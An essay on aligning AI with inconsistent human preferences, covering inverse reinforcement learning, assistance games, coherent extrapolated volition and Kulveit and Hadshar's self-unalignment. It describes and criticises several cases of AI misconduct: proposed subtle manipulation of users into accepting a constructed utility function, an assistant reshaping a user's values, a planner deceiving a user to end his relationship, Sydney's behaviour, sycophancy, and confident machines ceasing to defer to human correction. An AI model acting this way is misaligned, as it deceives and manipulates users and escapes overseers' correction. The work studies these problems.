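For the man with the gym membership, the model would probably treat the gym as his preference and television as a temptation. That may well be right, but his choices don't prove it. The model counts the choice he makes in advance as his preference because it defines a preference as what someone would choose without discounting. It would not help with Ana's cycle, since her three options are all equally far in the future. A designer could add a bias towards the most salient consideration, but would then have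 to specify which of her comparisons that bias distorted.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally that any list of known biases may leave out important ones. Rohin Shah and others suggested in 2019 that a system could learn people's biases from data, along with their preferences. But if the system can attribute any mistake to a person, it can make their choices fit any preferences.

### The anti-rational twin

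Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise by dividing a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns rewards into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts. Here are four ways to explain why Ana buys cigarettes:

| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To smoke | Rationally: she picks the best option |
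| Not to smoke | With a weak will: she picks the best option unless something tempts her |
| Not to smoke | Anti-rationally: she always picks the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | By habit: she buys cigarettes whatever she wants |

All four predict the same purchases. More generally, any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that links them, namely one that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

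The rational Ana and her anti-rational twin have opposite desires but behave identically in every situation. In the Boltzmann model, replacing β with −β and U with −U leaves the product βU unchanged, so every choice probability stays the same. Watching Ana for longer would not tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

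When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. By this measure the twin is about as simple as the original, because two minus signs add very little to a program. The weak-willed explanation probably needs a longer program than either, since it has to specify what tempts Ana and how strongly. They illustrate this with an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the bias would have to explain why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture, and their results on simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has fully defined.

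An AI system that acted on the wrong explanation could do serious damage. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make that policy at least half as bad as the worst one available.

Nobody believes that Ana is anti-rational, because people share assumptions about what human beings tend to want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and designers can build them into an AI. The assumption that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want is uncontroversial, but Ana's own friends might disagree about whether she wants to smoke or has a weak will. Asking her would help only if her answers were a better guide to what she wants than her purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values vary with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

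Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more informative assumption, called resource rationality, that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. A system that assumed this would give more weight to decisions people had thought about longer, so a carton Ana bought in a hurry would count less than a resolution she reached over a weekend. This is a reasonable way to exclude the twin, but it helps much less with the cycle, because Ana may have thought hard about all three comparisons.

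### Can uncertainty make up for a wrong model?

Stuart Russell, who leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, argues that machines should never be sure what people want. In a passage from his 2019 book, which Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating those predictions as "highly uncertain and incomplete". This uncertainty would give a machine a reason to let people correct it.

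Assistance games express this idea mathematically. A human and a machine share one utility function, but only the human knows it. The machine's only objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, which it must learn about from the human's behaviour. Suppose Ana's assistant could accept the job abroad on her behalf. It estimates a 0.6 probability that accepting would be worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability that it would be worth −10. Turning the job down would be worth 0.

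| What the assistant does | Expected utility for Ana |
|---|---|
| Accepts the job | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Turns it down | 0 |
| Asks Ana, who never errs | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Asks Ana, who errs one time in five | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4 |

Asking Ana is best as long as she makes a mistake less than two times in five. But if the assistant were certain that the job was good for her, any chance of her making a mistake would be a reason not to ask.

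Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others first analysed this game. Benavoli and colleagues have since proved similar results for machines that learn utilities from recorded choices. When the human makes mistakes, a machine defers only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not. In 1,000 games simulated by Benavoli's team, a machine that kept only its best estimate of the human's utilities never deferred.

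Russell's proposal works well when a machine might act on a bad guess, but less well when every guess it can make is wrong. If the assistant considers only ordinary utility functions, none of its hypotheses fits Ana's cycle, but its uncertainty still shrinks as the data come in. The standard error of the estimated difference between two options falls from about 0.9 after her first nine choices to about 0.09 after 900. By then the assistant is almost certain that she is nearly indifferent, and it has hardly any reason to ask her if asking takes even a little of her time. A careful designer would leave some probability for models in which Ana has no single utility function.

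### Forced choices

Benavoli and colleagues think much of the problem starts with data collection. Developers typically ask annotators which of two answers is better and don't let them say that they can't compare the two, so the data include a preference even when the annotator has none.

Suppose moving scores 9 for Ana's career and 2 for her family, while staying scores 2 and 9. To choose, she gives her career a weight w and her family a weight 1 − w, and chooses to move when w is above 1/2. The weight may drift from day to day, so she sometimes reverses her choice. But if the employer offers the same job at two salaries, she always takes the higher one, since no weighting favours the lower. Her reversals occur only where her two considerations conflict. A machine that treats these reversals as mistakes and is confident about what she wants will stop deferring to her.

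As a remedy, they propose letting people decline to choose and replacing the single utility with a vector that has a separate number for each consideration. One option beats another only if it is at least as good on every consideration and better on at least one. In a demonstration, their system recovered two hidden utility functions, up to a change of scale, from 100 choices in which the simulated person could keep more than one option. They also prove that with vector utilities, as in the original game, deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives.

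Two considerations with shifting weights can never produce Ana's cycle, but three can. Suppose three considerations rank her options as the three relatives did in the family vote, and each dominates her thinking a third of the time. She will then pick B over A, C over B and A over C, each two times in three, which matches her record exactly. A vector model could represent this as three options, none of which beats another on every consideration. Because these are gaps and not ties, adding a small bonus to one option would still give an assistant with this model no ground for choosing on her behalf.

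Vector utilities have drawbacks too. They are harder to estimate, and they often leave the machine with no best action, so it would probably have to consult people more. If the person also makes random mistakes and the machine is uncertain, whether the machine should defer depends on the case. Somebody must also decide which considerations get a number. Benavoli and colleagues call current alignment practice "flawed from the start" because it relies on forced choices. That seems too strong as a general verdict. An annotator who has to pick one of two adequate soup recipes loses little, but the loss matters more when the answers concern somebody's career or an ageing parent.

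### Preferentism in alignment research

These methods rest on what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the preferentist approach to alignment, which consists of four theses. Three have already come up: utility maximisation describes human behaviour well, it is the standard of rationality for people and machines, and aligning an AI system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences. The fourth is that aligning a system with several people means satisfying their combined preferences.

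Ana's cycle is evidence against the claim about human behaviour. But someone could agree that no utility function describes her and still want an assistant to serve the preferences she would have after correcting her mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject all four claims. They propose modelling people as evaluating their options by several standards, weighing those standards against one another where they can, and acting on a ranking that may have gaps. They would align an AI system with the norms of its social role instead of with preferences.

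In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment to find out how widely researchers hold such assumptions. They started from four influential papers, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by citation count and discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two team members then read each remaining paper and answered 13 questions about it.

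| Finding | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Do not define or describe values | 79% |
| Use preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Base values on principles instead | 9% |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% |
| Use utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly | 87% |
| Do not specify whose values to follow | 91% |
| Treat values as static | 53% |

The choice of starting papers probably raised some of these figures, since papers that cite work on human feedback are likely to use preferences. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the figure for utility maximisation is unsurprising, because RLHF involves it by design. Researchers can also use RLHF, like a questionnaire, without believing that preferences are all that matters.

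Smart and colleagues put average agreement between the readers at around 85%, but the 15 figures they list average about 70%. The readers gave the same answer 84% to 89% of the time about measurability, preferences and utility maximisation, and 75% of the time about whether a paper defined values. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as static, so the review gives little indication of how many researchers assume that people's values never change.

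## Resolving contradictions by idealising preferences

If people's choices contain mistakes, an AI system might do better to serve their idealised preferences, which are what they would want if they knew more, made no errors and had reflected enough. People make small corrections of this kind for each other, such as by telling a stranger that his train leaves from another platform. Some researchers would extend these corrections to everything a person wants, or everything humanity wants.

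### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is still box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should start from the volition of humankind as a whole. It would predict what people would want if:

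- they knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes;
- they thought faster, and so noticed better ways of getting what they want;
- they were more like the people they wish they were (Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that Fred would be horrified by the plan);
- they had "grown up farther together", having spent longer living and arguing with one another.

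The AI would act on these predicted wishes only where they agreed. Yudkowsky names three things that should make it more cautious. "Spread" is unpredictability in what a person would want. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is now. All three should limit what the AI can bring about more than what it can prevent. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might balance a weak, muddled preference of 60%.

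Where people's wishes fail to converge, the AI does not choose between them. If the future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, it leaves their options open and waits. If there is too much spread and muddle, it calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down rather than guessing. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate at all, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to "fail visibly and safely".

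He changed his mind about some of this before finishing the essay. He came to see the procedure as a way of asking humanity what kind of AI it wants, and he decided that his rules about how much agreement each action needs were optional. It is unclear whether he meant the rule against guessing to be optional too.

Yudkowsky was much more cautious about people extrapolating each other's wishes. He argued that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at this kind of prediction and too fond of running each other's lives. He thought different precautions would apply to a superintelligence. Ana's shopping assistant knows her only from a few months of orders and conversations, so the rule for people seems to suit it better.

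### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong, one of the two researchers who devised the anti-rational twin, has proposed a procedure for a single person. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast interview, describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions. Because any behaviour fits any preferences, Armstrong looks for preferences in how people think instead of in what they do:

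1. The system identifies partial preferences. These are comparisons that a person makes in her head between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. It also estimates how strongly she holds each one.
2. It fills in missing comparisons with short hypothetical questions. A long or strange question might create a preference instead of revealing one.
3. It sorts the preferences into levels. At the bottom are preferences about the world and about what kind of person to be. Above them are meta-preferences, which are preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be more generous. Some meta-preferences concern the synthesis itself, like a wish for simple values.
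4. It combines the highest level first and uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences below. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes this top-down order, in which the system updates its procedure after each level.
5. It groups similar preferences, extends them to situations the person has never considered, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. The total is her utility function.
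6. The designers check that the function would not lead to some disaster.

Armstrong calls this utility function a construction and does not claim that it was inside the person all along. He would rather it were adequate than elegant. He wants a utility function because it is likely to stay stable when an AI system modifies itself and easy to transfer from one system or situation to another. Someone could accept these engineering reasons without believing that people ought to be consistent.

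The procedure removes preferences that rest on false beliefs, but it does not otherwise improve people who don't want to improve. For example, it gives a bigot who is content with his bigotry a bigoted utility function. Yudkowsky's procedure might change him more, since it is also based on what he would want after growing up longer with everybody else.

### Ana's smoking and Ana's move

Suppose Armstrong's system gives Ana's desire for cigarettes a weight of 5 and her desire to protect her health a weight of 4. If it only added these up, her utility function would favour smoking. But she also wishes she didn't want cigarettes. If this meta-preference halves the weight of the craving to 2.5, her utility function favours quitting.

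The numbers are invented, and a meta-preference that cut the craving by less than a fifth would leave her smoking. But the likely corrections (better information about lung disease, a calmer moment and her own wish to be different) all count against the cigarettes, and she has no wish to care less about her health. Her purchases are therefore easy to class as errors.

Her choice among staying, moving and commuting is different. She has three concerns, and each option satisfies two of them:

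| Option | Career | Time with her father | No weekly flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay (A) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Move (B) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Commute (C) | Yes | Yes | No |

An option's total is the sum of the weights of the concerns it satisfies, so the best option is the one that sacrifices the concern with the least weight. Each of Ana's three choices puts one concern above another, so the weights would have to be career > father > flights > career, which repeats her original cycle.

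Equal weights would produce a three-way tie, as the Bradley–Terry model did. More information might not break the tie, since Ana may already know the salary, her father's state of health and the flight times. A meta-preference could break it. If she wished she were less afraid of flying, the flights would count for less and commuting would win. If she wished she were less ambitious, staying would win. But she may have both wishes or neither, and a system that asked her about one might create that wish.

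Armstrong worries little about contradictory preferences because he thinks a compromise is nearly always available. He suggests that an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games. Ana might likewise persuade her employer to let her work from her father's town for half of each month. That would be an excellent outcome, but it is a fourth option, and the assistant still wouldn't know how to rank the other three.

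Ana may also reject the result. Armstrong concedes that when a machine tells people what they really prefer, they will almost inevitably answer "no!" He suggests involving them in constructing the utility function, and adds that if it seemed safe, designers might want the AI to manipulate people subtly into accepting it. One reader objected that people who found out would trust the AI less and rebel more. Nudging could also create the preference that the assistant claimed to serve. This would happen if it nudged Ana towards commuting, but not if it nudged her towards quitting, which she had already resolved to do.

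### Is there a rational agent inside?

Behavioural welfare economists, who judge policies by their effect on people who make mistakes, face a similar problem. Economists have traditionally asked how well a policy satisfies the preferences that people's choices reveal. If those choices depend on framing or temptation, economists can instead ask how well the policy satisfies latent preferences, the ones people would act on if they made no mistakes.

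Suppose a patient thinks living with chronic pain is exactly as good as a treatment with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. If full health has utility 1 and death has utility 0, expected utility theory gives living in pain a utility of 0.9. But people tend to give small risks too much weight, and on one widely used estimate they treat a 90% chance of a good outcome as if it were about 71%. Correcting for this bias lowers the utility of living in pain to about 0.71. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed corrections of this type in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (2001). The correction could change which treatment a doctor recommends, and it assumes that the patient would weigh risks as expected utility theory requires if nothing distorted their judgement.

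Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this assumption treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have plenty of evidence about the shell, but they have not found any mental process that would produce consistent preferences if the biases were removed. For example, someone in a cafeteria might take whichever comes first on the counter, cake or fruit, even though he knows what both are and has no false beliefs about the counter. Thinking harder need not tell him which he "really" prefers, because he may have no preference that is independent of the display.

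This objection is serious for economists who claim to recover people's true preferences. It is less serious for Armstrong, who says openly that he is constructing preferences, or for Yudkowsky, who expects to find muddle. Both still need to explain why a person should accept the result.

The economist Douglas Bernheim replies in *In Defense of Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2021) that the field does not need an inner rational agent. In earlier work with Antonio Rangel, he proposed setting aside choices people make because they misunderstand their options, as Fred does with the boxes. One option then counts as better for a person than another only if they never choose the second when the first is available. In the cafeteria, neither cake nor fruit counts as better than the other, though both may count as better than a sandwich the customer never takes.

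Bernheim's approach avoids the objection, but only because it leaves many options unranked. Ana picked each option over each rival at least once in the nine choices her assistant recorded, so the rule ranks none of the options. Her smoking is also a problem for the rule, because if she understands the risks, her purchases count as much as the evenings when she refuses a cigarette. To call the purchases mistakes, an economist would have to show that she misunderstands something, such as how hard it will be to quit later. Sugden prefers to judge policies by the opportunities they give people instead of ranking outcomes by preference.

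### The order of reflection

Even without an inner rational agent, a person might arrive at consistent preferences by thinking for long enough. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) discusses the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would value it. One case that makes this view attractive is Francene, who loses money to a cycle like Ana's but would settle on a single ranking if she thought about the loss.

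In Francene's case, Carlsmith simply stipulates which ranking she would reach. Ana's depends on how she goes about it. Suppose she compares two options, drops the loser and then compares the winner with the third:

| She first compares | Winner | She then compares it with | She ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying and moving | Moving | Commuting | Commuting |
| Moving and commuting | Commuting | Staying | Staying |
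| Commuting and staying | Staying | Moving | Moving |

Each time, Ana has the same information and follows the same three preferences at every step. Only the order differs. If she kept going to make sure of her answer, she would never stop.

Carlsmith worries about order on a larger scale, because the books a person reads and the people he meets early on affect what he makes of later ones. He imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist, although it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. Before reading it, the altruist would call the novel brainwashing, and afterwards he would say it had opened his eyes. If idealisation requires knowing everything, he has to read it. But he could know all the facts and still not know which verdict to trust, because on this view there is no independent truth about values for either to match.

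Letting him choose for himself how to reflect may not resolve the contradiction, because, as Carlsmith answers, people can be as torn about this as about anything else. Leaving the choice to the idealised person is circular, and even a brainwashed person may approve of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith considers two replies. The first is that different routes of reflection might lead to the same preferences. The second is that even if they don't, the results may still agree enough to be useful, since hardly any reflective version of a person would devote their life to eating bricks. Yudkowsky's notion of spread suggests a third reply. An AI system could simulate many orders of reflection, act where nearly all of them agree, and leave the person's options open where they don't. This seems to be the best reply, but it wouldn't resolve every contradiction. The simulated Anas might agree that she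 should stop smoking but disagree about where she should live, and the assistant would then have to leave the second decision to her.

Carlsmith similarly concludes that people cannot forever try to approximate the person they would become under ideal conditions, and have to create themselves, often "in the here and now".

### Would reflection bring people together?

Coherent extrapolated volition can do much for humanity only if people's idealised wishes agree. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call the assumption of such agreement the Axiom of Rational Convergence in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. The axiom is that rational agents would reach a single correct set of beliefs and values if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability and were free from bias and coercion. They compare it to Euclid's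 parallel axiom, which geometers can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They think that AI researchers who dropped the convergence axiom would stop treating moral disagreement as an error and ask how people who will go on disagreeing can live together. Courts, parliaments and habits of compromise already help people do this.

Leibo and colleagues point to disagreements that persist despite more education, more information and more time to think. These disagreements are evidence against convergence among actual people, but they do not establish what people would think under ideal conditions, which nobody has observed. Since nobody has observed the convergence either, it would be rash to make an AI system's good behaviour depend on it.

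Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that there was a single grand moral theory for everyone to find, and he wanted the AI to hold back where wishes diverged. If they diverged everywhere, an AI that followed this rule would do very little. This caution does not answer another objection from Leibo and colleagues, which is that the proposal gives the ideal authority over what people want now, even if the ideal is unreachable, and treats their inconsistencies as noise. A defence of the proposal has to explain why the idealised self's preferences should prevail, and predicting that everyone's idealised selves would agree does not explain this.

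They treat standards of evidence as just as culturally contingent as other norms, which is further than they need to go. The diamond is in box B whatever Fred's community believes. Elsewhere they distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those that stem from incompatible values. A designer who used that distinction could correct people's factual errors without assuming that their values would converge.

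### Aiming above people's actual preferences

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, also reject waiting for humanity's wishes to converge, but they don't want AI systems to serve people's preferences as they are. Their best evidence is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. People say they want accurate and honest answers but often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so a system trained on those ratings learns to flatter them. Similarly, people who would say they value sleep stay up watching videos.

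Kazeev and Phan think that even perfectly consistent preferences can be harmful. Where people get jobs through family connections, it makes sense for each applicant to use them, and an AI that helped everybody do so would entrench the practice. Some of their survey evidence for this is weak. They cite the 68% of Europeans who agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but this shows what people think happens rather than what they want. A more telling result is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable.

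Their remedy is a set of minimum requirements that no preference can override. An AI system should pursue competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but only within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. If no answer meets all three constraints, it should refuse. For example, a medical assistant should not exaggerate the benefits of tablets, even if patients would then take them more reliably, because it should not trade honesty for a good result. Beyond these requirements, Kazeev and Phan would let AI systems adapt to the many values on which people reasonably differ.

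They anticipate the objection that this floor is itself a product of Western culture. They admit that it belongs to a tradition, but argue that something other than public approval can test each part of it:

| Part of the floor | What tests it | What it requires from Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The facts | Nothing |
| Honesty | The system's own estimates of what is true | Nothing |
| Lawfulness | Predictable rules that apply equally to everyone | Nothing |
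| Competence | Results, measured against the user's goal | A goal |

The three constraints do not require Ana to have consistent preferences. Her assistant can tell her the truth about the salary, the flights and her father's health without knowing how she ranks her options. Competence requires a goal, but Kazeev and Phan treat the choice between contested goals as a legitimate value trade-off, which the floor leaves open. Ana disagrees with herself about her goal, so the floor limits how the assistant may treat her while she decides without settling which life it should help her towards.

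Appealing to Ana's aspirations helps with the cigarettes, since she aspires to quit, but not with the move, because she aspires both to be a devoted daughter and to make a career abroad. Kazeev and Phan also want researchers to train systems on what people would prefer if they knew the consequences. That would require some form of idealisation, which would have the same trouble with cases like Ana's.

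The floor protects Ana in a way that idealisation alone would not. Kazeev and Phan point out that an AI following Yudkowsky's proposal might conclude that idealised humanity approves of some lies told out of kindness, and then tell them. Their honesty constraint forbids this, and it would also forbid the subtle manipulation Armstrong describes wherever that relied on deceit. But they let an AI choose what to emphasise and the order in which it presents information, as an honest doctor can. Given Ana's preferences, an assistant that told her only the truth could still determine where she lived by choosing which two options she compared first.

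## A person as several parts that want different things

Ana might rank her three options separately by her care for her father, her ambition and her need for rest, and each ranking might be consistent. Her cycle would arise only when she combined them. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) argue that people consist of parts with different aims, and that proposals for aligning AI usually neglect this. Kulveit, interviewed by Filan (2024) in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, leads a research group that studies systems made up of both humans and AIs.

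### Is Ana aligned with herself?

Kulveit and Hadshar treat alignment as a relation between two systems. An AI system is aligned with a person if it does what the person wants, so alignment depends as much on the person as on the AI. They then ask whether the relation is reflexive, meaning that everyone is aligned with themselves, just as everyone is as old as themselves. A person whose parts want different things is not aligned with herself, a condition called self-unalignment.

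Whether Ana meets it depends on the standard. If what she wants is whatever she ends up choosing, she passes trivially, even while she is paying for cigarettes. If it is what each of her parts wants, she fails, because no single place to live is best for all of them. Kulveit and Hadshar think that under most current definitions of alignment, people either fail or get no clear result, which casts doubt on the definitions.

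A defender of those definitions could reply that an assistant may meet a standard that Ana doesn't. Doctors often look after their patients' health better than the patients do, and that doesn't make health a bad aim. But doctors have a fairly good idea of what health is, while an assistant told to do what Ana wants has no comparable aim until somebody decides how to combine her conflicting wants. Her failure to meet the standard shows that the instruction is incomplete, though it may still be a good one once someone completes it.

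To illustrate the problem, Kulveit and Hadshar use a toy model in which a person has:

- a set of parts with different goals, motivations or preferences;
- a model of the world, which all the parts share;
- an aggregation mechanism, which turns what the parts want into actions.

Treating the parts as agents is only sometimes useful, so "Ana's ambition wants to move" may just be shorthand.

### Three parts and four rules

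Suppose Ana's parts score her options out of 10 and the scores are comparable, so a point for rest matters as much as a point for care. This is a strong assumption.

| Part | Stay (A) | Move (B) | Commute (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Ambition | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Rest | 7 | 10 | 1 |

Each part has a consistent ranking, but different rules for combining them lead to different lives:

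| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Beats C | Beats A | Beats B | A cycle |
| Add the scores | 17 | 18 | 15 | Move |
| Multiply the scores | 0 | 0 | 45 | Commute |
| Add, counting care twice | 27 | 18 | 20 | Stay |

The parts rank the options just as the three relatives did in the family vote, so majority voting among them produces Ana's cycle.

Each of the other rules has some merit. Adding picks the option with the highest total. Multiplying rules out any option that gives a part nothing, so commuting wins despite having the lowest total. Counting care twice might suit someone who thinks a duty to a parent outweighs a wish for an easier week.

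Some of the results also depend on how Ana's scores are measured. Doubling all of care's scores changes which option has the highest total but not which has the highest product. Adding 5 to every score keeps the totals in the same order but changes the products to 900, 975 and 840, so moving wins. An assistant that multiplied the scores would therefore need to know what zero means for each part. Majority voting avoids these problems because it uses only each part's ranking, but it fails to pick an option.

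Treating Ana as three perfectly rational parts is a simplification, since psychologists have not found perfectly rational agents inside people. Her ambition, for example, might waver between salary and prestige, and would then have parts of its own. In the discussion of Kulveit and Hadshar's post, Vojta Kovarik suggested that people are so unlike utility maximisers that researchers should first work out what it means to align an AI with a finite-state machine, a simple device that switches between a fixed number of states. The simplification does not undermine the example, because even if Ana's parts were as orderly as the table shows, "what Ana wants" would have no single answer without a rule for settling disagreements between them.

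### Output, parts or a model of the whole

Kulveit and Hadshar find three ways of handling a divided person implicit in existing proposals, and they think each of them goes wrong.

An AI system can follow the output of the person's aggregation mechanism, which consists of her choices and requests. The system then misses whatever the mechanism leaves out, just as election results leave out some of what voters care about. A capable system may also learn how the mechanism works and find that it can win approval by interfering with it. In one example, a user asks an assistant for help with being more productive at work. Friends, family, sport and art compete with work for the user's attention, so the assistant makes the user stop caring about them. It may understand that the user didn't "really" want this, but it is following the request. A designer could forbid the assistant to change what people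 care about, but that rule goes beyond following the output, and the designer would have to specify which kinds of influence it covers.

Alternatively, the system can serve the parts directly. It could learn what each part wants and combine those wants by a better procedure than the person's own, much as a group might replace a hurried vote with a proper negotiation. But it could also override decisions the person has actually made. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine someone who asks an assistant to choose a holiday destination for him and his partner. The assistant simulates years of his internal dialogue and concludes that he stays in the relationship only because he is afraid of living alone. So it books somewhere horrible to provoke a fight that will end the relationship.

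The planner is wrong to deceive the user, which a rule of honesty would prevent, and to treat its own simulation as better authority than his decision to stay. An honest planner would tell him what it had inferred and then book a decent hotel. It would still serve his parts in one sense, by giving him information they could use, but it would let him decide how to combine what they want.

Another approach is to train a large model on everything about the person, including the parts, how they interact and the picture of the world they share, and then give this model more computing power. Kulveit and Hadshar say that large language models do something similar, and that this is roughly what happens when developers ignore the problem. They worry that the result will depend on which features are easy to represent and how each changes with scale. Suppose a system picked up only half of Ana's need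 for rest, because tired people write fewer messages about it. The totals would be 13.5 for staying, 13 for moving and 14.5 for commuting, so the system would recommend commuting, even though nobody had decided to count her rest at half its weight.

A reader, avturchin, proposed avoiding these problems by having AI systems do what people say and cause no damage. Another reader, Matthew Opitz, replied that people disagree about what counts as damage, for example over surgery to lengthen the leg bones. Kulveit answered that doing what people say is just another way of following the output, and that the things people say can also conflict. A strict rule against causing damage could mean doing nothing, since almost any action risks some harm. For Ana, doing nothing means staying, which damages her career.

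### Was Sydney aligned?

Kulveit and Hadshar apply their argument to Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. In a conversation with a New York Times reporter, Sydney wrote about hacking and spreading misinformation, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Most people saw this as obvious misalignment, but the reporter presumably wanted a shocking story as well as a stable marriage. He got the story and stayed with his wife. Kulveit and Hadshar also suppose that Microsoft told the chatbot to be inoffensive, helpful and engaging, and that part of the company feared bad publicity while another part wanted attention. They argue that almost any behaviour counts as aligned under some unstated way of settling such conflicts, though they do not claim that Sydney was aligned.

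A commenter called Mazianni went further and argued that Sydney was completely aligned with the reporter, who had asked it to express repressed emotions, and that the reporter was self-unaligned. This is too generous to Sydney, because a reporter can want to find out whether a chatbot will say alarming things and also want it not to say them, and satisfying the first wish doesn't satisfy the second. The example still shows why developers should state in advance how a system ought to treat conflicting wishes, so that they can later tell whether it has failed.

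### Preferences about the conflict

Ana might have meta-preferences, such as a wish to be less ambitious, that would settle the conflict. Kulveit and Hadshar object that including meta-preferences moves it up a level. There may be many combinations of preferences and meta-preferences that endorse themselves, so that further reflection would not change them. They call these combinations fixed points. For example, Ana would be at a fixed point if she either became less ambitious or learned to live far from her father, and was glad of the change.

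Charlie Steiner, who favours using meta-preferences, replied that it would be wild to expect a single fixed point, and that any process said to have one must have been biased. He thought plenty of the fixed points are good, so people only need a process they have reason to trust. Kulveit answered that he worried less about the number of fixed points than about setting up a process one doesn't understand and ending up with a bad outcome. He would expect reasonable results from people deliberating for thousands of years, but not from a series of language models each deciding how to train the next.

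Steiner is probably right that an acceptable process doesn't have to produce a single answer. All three of Ana's options could lead to a good life. But if several answers are acceptable, Ana has a better claim to choose among them than the process does, even if the process is trustworthy.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use meta-preferences as limits on what an AI system may do to a person, instead of adding them to the things it tries to satisfy. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. One limit, which they call inner coherence, concerns conflict between the layers:

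Σ γᵗ Dₜ ≤ ε

Here Dₜ measures how much the layers disagree at time t, γ is a number up to 1 that can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the amount of conflict the designer will tolerate. If the system uses only rankings, it can measure disagreement by counting the pairs of options that two layers rank differently, then adding up the counts for every two layers. Any two of Ana's layers (care, ambition and rest) disagree about two of the three pairs, so the total is 6, the maximum for three rankings of three options.

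This approach works best when one preference serves another. Kanwal and Tran describe someone who works for money to support a family, until the work starts to harm the family. The person can then change the job and keep the commitment to the family. Ana's smoking also fits, because a short-term want conflicts with the kind of person she wants to be. But care, ambition and rest all matter to her in the long run, and none is a means to another, so it isn't obvious which one to revise.

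Kanwal and Tran describe ε as a limit on the conflict that a system may induce, but the formula also counts conflict that Ana had before she used an assistant. If ε were low, an assistant that left her as she was would break the limit, and it could comply only by changing her. Counting only the conflict that the assistant adds would avoid this problem. Kanwal and Tran do have other constraints, including one against manipulation and one that requires the person to endorse the outcome at the end, although by then the assistant may have influenced what she endorses.

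### Deliberation, bargaining and markets

The parts could take longer to work out their disagreements. Kulveit and Hadshar like the idea of letting people deliberate for thousands of years under an AI's protection, but point out that the AI would already have to be largely aligned to run this safely. They think coherent extrapolated volition addresses the right problem but is far from anything an engineer could turn into a training objective. A commenter called baturinsky argued that people value thinking and arguing about their values, so leaving decisions about values to people where possible should be one of an AI's final goals, not only a precaution.

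Negotiation between Ana's parts would depend on what happens if they fail to agree. The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over what each would get in that case. Multiplying Ana's scores follows his proposal if failure is worth zero to every part. But if her parts cannot agree, she will probably stay where she is. Her care prefers staying to both moving and commuting, so it could veto them. Each option is some part's favourite, so whichever one was the default would win unless somebody found a fourth. Giving the parts more computing power to bargain with would not solve this, and Kulveit and Hadshar add that nobody knows whether the existing balance between the parts would survive, or whether it should.

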